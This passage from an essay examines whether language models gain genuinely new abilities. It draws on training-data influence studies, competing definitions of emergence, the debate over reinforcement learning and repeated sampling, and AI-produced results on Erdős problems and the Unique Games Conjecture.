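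If the models rely on methods, the same documents should influence the answers to many questions of the same type. They did for most of the mathematical tasks but not for most factual questions. The pattern was mostly absent for questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no calculation, so wording alone doesn't explain it, though the format of the written steps explained part of it.

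Ruis and colleagues searched only a small sample of the training text, so the models could have relied on rare documents outside it, perhaps including some with the exact answers. The researchers consider this unlikely, partly because the tasks are so simple and the influential documents they found are so relevant.

A very common fact, such as 7 − 4 = 3, may appear in so many training documents that no single one matters much. A model could therefore have memorized each small subtraction and learned only the order of the steps from the influential documents. The method also treats attention as fixed, so it can't show how the models learned which numbers to subtract from which.

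Individual documents mattered less for mathematical questions than for factual ones, and the difference was larger in the 35-billion-parameter model, even on questions that both models had answered. But the fall from 55% to 30% on factual questions probably occurred because the larger model was given more obscure ones. The researchers also chose mathematical tasks that each model already solved at least 80% of the time, so the experiment can't show what changed when the models first learned them.

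If the answer appears in the most influential training documents, the model probably recalled it. The model may still have recalled an answer that doesn't appear in a sample of those documents. If the influential documents contain a formula for solving the problem, that is good evidence that the model uses more than stored answers. It is weaker evidence of a new ability, because the training text already contained the method.

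## What counts as a new ability

A model that applies a formula from its training text to new numbers has done more than recall an answer. Whether it has a new ability depends on the definition, and researchers use at least four:

- An ability is new if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. This is the 2022 definition of Wei and colleagues.
- An ability is new if it extends to inputs outside coverage, which no chain of swaps supported by the training examples could reach.
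- An ability is new if a model solves problems that an earlier version of it, before some further training, can't solve even in a very large number of attempts.
- An ability is new if it comes from a new internal organization, such as one general procedure in place of many separate associations.

Each of these definitions compares a model with something different: smaller models, the training text, the model's own earlier state, or the way its network worked before. So an ability can count as new under one definition but not another.

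### Sudden change and internal organization

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) defend the definition based on internal organization. They take the word "emergence" from the study of complex systems. Fluid dynamics, for instance, uses pressure and total mass to predict how water flows, without tracking molecules. They argue that a language model's ability is likewise emergent only if the network has formed a small set of internal variables that explain its behaviour without reference to individual weights. A sudden rise in accuracy isn't enough. A program may go from useless to working perfectly when someone adds the last loop, but that improvement isn't emergent.

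Krakauer and colleagues' best example from language-model research is OthelloGPT, a transformer that formed an internal representation of the Othello board although researchers trained it only on legal moves. The result doesn't involve scale, so it doesn't meet the 2022 definition. They are cautious even about this case. Another study described the internal board as a large "bag of heuristics", and there was only weak evidence that the network used it to predict legal moves.

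Induction heads are a firmer case because small models demonstrably rely on them. The heads apply one short rule to any tokens, so they meet the internal definition. But they mostly don't meet the definition based on scale, because all models with more than one layer acquire them at about the same point in training.

GPT-3's improvement in arithmetic, by contrast, fits the 2022 definition, but nobody has shown what changed inside the models. Krakauer and colleagues quote accuracies on three-digit addition of 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. Most of this rise comes after 13 billion parameters, whereas accuracy on BIG-Bench's mixed arithmetic test jumped at 13 billion.

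Whether an ability counts as new under the 2022 definition also depends on how people train the smaller models. For instance, training on practice questions from other tests made MMLU accuracy start rising at much smaller model sizes. An ability can therefore stop counting as new in large models even if those models don't change.

### Reinforcement learning and repeated sampling

The definition based on repeated attempts comes from a dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new skills or only makes it more likely to use skills it already had. For mathematics and code, the model usually writes many answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful answers more probable. This improves scores on reasoning tests.

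If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1%, that is 15% for 16 attempts and 92% for 256.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. With one attempt per problem, the trained versions did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

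An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the original model has a 2% chance on every problem. Training raises the chance to 90% on 60% of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest:

| Attempts per problem | Original model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 54% |
| 16 | 28% | 60% |
| 128 | 92% | 60% |

With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that the original model had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The pattern also held for programming, where lucky guesses rarely pass all the tests. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning doesn't produce fundamentally new reasoning. But a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions stayed ahead of the original even with many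 attempts.

Some later results are consistent with this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on one attempt by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, from 0.667 to 0.633. The drop is weak evidence because it could reflect a single problem, with 20 out of 30 solved before and 19 after.

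A language model gives nearly every answer some probability, so with enough attempts it would eventually write almost any solution. A definition of new ability based on repeated sampling therefore needs a limit on the number of attempts, k. With a limit, though, a model can seem to gain a new ability on long problems when it has only become more reliable at steps it could already do. Suppose a solution has 50 steps and the original model gets each one right 80% of the time. It completes the solution about once in 70,000 attempts, so 1,024 attempts will probably all fail. If training raises the success rate per step to 98%, a single attempt works 36% of the time.

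### Composing known rules

Researchers have to check the individual steps to rule out this explanation. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) designed a task that makes this possible in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small transformer from scratch on random chains of rewriting steps over 20 symbols. One rule might replace "ae" with "c", and another might replace "bc" with "a". Each step in the training text applied only one rule.

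The model was then trained with reinforcement learning to reduce a long string to a single symbol within 256 tokens. The reward depended only on the format and the final symbol. On the harder problems, applying the rules one by one would take more than 256 tokens, so the model couldn't solve them just by applying each rule more reliably. It needed shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" directly with "a".

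Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts per problem. That puts its average success rate at each level below about 1 in 5,000. Afterwards, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It first got better at single rules, and valid shortcuts became common only later in training.

The researchers also fine-tuned the model on its own successful attempts. The model improved faster at first, then levelled off. It copied everything in a successful attempt, including invalid steps that happened not to spoil the result. The reinforcement-learning method instead compared successes with failures on the same problem, which discouraged steps that were common in failures.

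Shortcuts appeared reliably only if the original training text often contained several reductions in a row. When the researchers kept the total number of reductions the same but made consecutive reductions rarer, the model developed far fewer shortcuts.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment on simplifying logic circuits, using Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at four levels that required shortcuts, with 16 attempts at each problem. Before this training, it rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 attempts at each. The trained model also applied one simplification correctly in 7 of 9 circuits, although training had neither demonstrated nor required it.

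The string shortcuts count as a new ability under one definition but not under a stricter one. They meet the first because repeated sampling did not produce them, at least in 1,024 attempts. The stricter definition requires that neither stored answers nor swaps of known parts can explain the success. Going from "bae" to "a" only requires knowing that "ae" can stand in for "c", which the training text had shown. That makes the shortcut a swap of known parts, if the idea is applied a little more loosely than in k-coverage, which covers only inputs of fixed length.

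### When reinforcement learning teaches composition

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, studied composition in an ordinary pretrained model. They first taught it a set of string functions, such as reversing or repeating a string, under meaningless names. The model then had to work out the results of nested functions without seeing their definitions. According to a 2025 blog post about the study, with the same title, reinforcement learning on single functions didn't teach the model to nest them. Once training included some problems with two functions, the model also improved on deeper nesting. The skill also helped with an arithmetic puzzle if the model had already learned the basic skills for it.

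On problems with one or two functions, the advantage over the original model shrank as the number of attempts grew, as it did in Yue's experiments, but a large advantage remained on problems with three or more. Yuan and colleagues argue that repeated sampling seems to show no new skills mainly when the original model already does well on the test.

Other work finds that reinforcement learning teaches composition only if the model has already been trained on simple cases of it. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model learned through reinforcement learning to solve chains of three to five algebra problems, but only if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Knowing how to solve the separate problems wasn't enough. This may be because the reinforcement learning used long chains, and a model that never completes one has no success to learn from, whereas Yuan's model could practise on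 pairs.

In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models wrote programs that simulate bouncing objects. Their success rate on unseen combinations of familiar features rose from almost zero to 60–70%, but it stayed near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion.

The two sides of the dispute mostly studied different situations. On problems that the original model sometimes solves, reinforcement learning mainly raises the chance of a correct answer. It can also produce combinations that the original model almost never does, if the model has the parts and sometimes succeeds at simpler combinations. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) likewise concludes that changing the odds of existing answers can't explain all the gains.

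### The Erdős problems

Open mathematical problems are a harder test of novelty because, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* points out, the literature has no complete solution for a model to reproduce. But it is hard to know which problems are really open. Thomas Bloom's online database lists more than a thousand questions posed by Paul Erdős, and "open" there means roughly that someone has looked for a published solution and not found one. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that the database had not marked as solved.

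Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a Google DeepMind research agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems then listed as open. Its built-in checker passed 212 answers. Mathematicians could clearly grade 200 of these:

| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but for a reading of the question that Erdős didn't intend | 50 |
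| Correct for the intended question | 13 |

Five of the 13 solutions seemed novel, though three of them solved only part of a problem. The other eight problems already had solutions. Aletheia found five of those solutions in the literature. It wrote its own solutions to the other three problems, and people later found earlier ones.

Problem 397 is one of the three. Aletheia found a simple counterexample, and the problem later turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The researchers read Aletheia's working and saw no sign that it had copied a published solution. Aletheia may still have learned one in training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism".

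Checking for earlier solutions took longer than checking the mathematics. The number of seemingly novel solutions fell from nine to five, and Feng and colleagues describe their classification as an upper bound on novelty. They think it plausible that people found the remaining solutions years ago but didn't consider them worth publishing. Their experts think none of the five would make a research paper by itself. The solution to problem 652 follows immediately from published results. The solution to problem 1051 uses a classical idea, but Feng and colleagues know of no human argument that obviously inspired it.

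A later result on another Erdős problem is much stronger. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he believed his own construction could not be substantially improved. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the record stood for eight decades until an internal OpenAI model beat it. OpenAI says the key ideas came from algebraic number theory, a distant part of mathematics. The ideas were already known, but using them this way gave a result that most experts had thought false.

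### The Unique Games proof

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about how hard it is to satisfy many rules at once. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) explains it with a map. Each pair of neighbouring regions has its own rule, so the colour of one determines the colour of the other. If a colouring can satisfy every rule, it is easy to find, because one can choose a colour for one region and follow the rules from there. According to the conjecture, the problem becomes NP-hard once a few rules have to fail. With enough colours, finding a colouring that satisfies just 1% of the rules would be hard even if some colouring satisfies 99%.

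OpenAI published a proof by an unreleased model on 6 October 2026. Proofs of this kind turn a problem already known to be hard into a set of colouring rules. They use a code that rewrites a possible answer in a long, redundant form, and a test that checks only a few positions of the encoded answer. A properly encoded answer must pass the test almost every time, and anything else that passes often must have enough structure to reveal a real answer.

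*What the Machine Invented* (2026), which searches OpenAI's proofs for new tools, identifies a "latent alphabet gadget" as the new component. The gadget has two parts, a map C from long strings of bits to shorter ones and a rule for adding random noise to the input. They have to meet two conflicting requirements:

1. The noise rarely changes the output of C, so properly encoded answers pass the test.
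2. Any sufficiently rich family of parity checks on the input (tests for an odd number of ones among chosen bits) detects the noise at least one time in eight.

The gadget uses a nonlinear map because a linear one would not work. A linear map's output bits would themselves be parity checks, so noise that rarely changed them would also escape detection. Because of the second requirement, anything that often passes the test must have a simple structure, and an existing theorem by Khot, Minzer and Safra then applies without changes.

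A day after OpenAI released its new proofs, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of them so far. He quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years. She called the construction a "completely new bizarre code" and noted that it was neither the long code nor the short code, both familiar in the field. She also found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help. It cited a lot of earlier work without explaining why that work applied despite known impossibility results.

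### The argument from the missing source

The proof suggests a simple argument against the view that models only retrieve answers:

1. A retrieved answer needs a source.
2. Nobody has found a source for this proof.
3. The proof is correct.
4. Therefore the model did not retrieve it.

Correctness matters because a model can make up a wrong proof without any source. It is sound to treat the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture as correct, because Lean, a program that checks every logical step, has accepted it, and *What the Machine Invented* lists the Lean version as covering the full statement. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that some other Lean versions in the same release appeared to prove less than the papers did. It also reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the release's 722 papers, but those were about algebraic geometry.

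The search for a source is convincing for the theorem as a whole, because Unique Games was among the best-known open questions in computer science and specialists are very unlikely to have missed a published proof. Many of the Erdős problems were obscure, so a solution to one of them could go unnoticed in an old paper.

The closest recent work that specialists have pointed to is a 95-page proof that Yumou Fei, Shuo Wang and Dor Minzer posted on 14 September. It also uses a new code, but it proves a weaker statement, in which each colour on one side allows up to four on the other. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that rumours of OpenAI's proof had reached Minzer on 11 September, so the preprint is an unlikely source for OpenAI's proof.

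The evidence that the gadget is new is weaker. *What the Machine Invented* reports only that an initial search found no match. Another field may have an equivalent construction under a different name, and the Erdős study shows that a longer search can reduce the number of results counted as novel. OpenAI's training text isn't public, so outsiders can't search it.

The premise that a retrieved answer needs a source holds only if the model retrieves the whole answer at once. In Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval", a model mixes remembered pieces, and the pieces of a proof could come from hundreds of papers, none of which contains the proof. The argument therefore rules out copying, but the model could still have recombined pieces it remembered.

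A new result and a new method are also different things, and the argument establishes only the first. The cases above differ mainly in their methods:

| Problem | Result | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős 397 | Known | Simple counterexample to a variant of a contest problem |
| Erdős 652 | Seemingly new | Immediate use of published results |
| Erdős 1051 | Seemingly new | Classical idea, no obvious human model |
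| Unit distances | New | Known number theory in a new use |
| Unique Games | New | Apparently new gadget, combined with known theorems |

How new a method looks depends on what counts as a part. Lean breaks every proof into a few kinds of logical step. At that level, even the best human mathematicians' proofs recombine known parts, so nothing would count as new. The strict definition of a new ability is useful only if "swap" is defined narrowly. Chang's group counts a swap only when training examples show that the two parts behave alike, which they could not have done for a gadget that was not in the training text.

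I think the Unique Games proof is therefore the best candidate so far for a new ability in the strict sense. The case would be much weaker if someone found the gadget in earlier work, or showed that the model had assembled it from familiar pieces by routine substitutions.

### Scale was not the only ingredient

GPT-3 was trained to predict text, and it did arithmetic by writing out the answer directly. The systems that solved open problems were also trained in reasoning and used far more computation when answering. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's model tried thousands of problems. Each one it solved took, on average, about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI also measured how often its models solved the unit-distance problem when they used different amounts of computation to answer.

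Some systems also divide up the work. Turturean's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) used many copies of an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups. Some copies searched for existing ideas, while others proposed new ones, combined and tested them, or supervised the work. Such a system can solve problems that a single copy of the same model would fail to solve in one answer.

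More computation at answer time can produce a sharp rise by itself. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and a checker can recognize a correct proof. With 3,000 independent attempts, the chance of success rises to about 95%, though the number of parameters and the training text stay the same. A larger model might also raise the chance per attempt, perhaps steeply, but we can't tell from a finished proof how much model size and repeated attempts each contributed.

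The proofs show that these systems have the ability, but they don't show that more parameters or more text alone produced it. To find out, researchers would have to give models of several sizes the same training in reasoning and the same amount of computation per problem, then repeat the comparison with different amounts of training text. No such comparison appears to be public for research-level mathematics.
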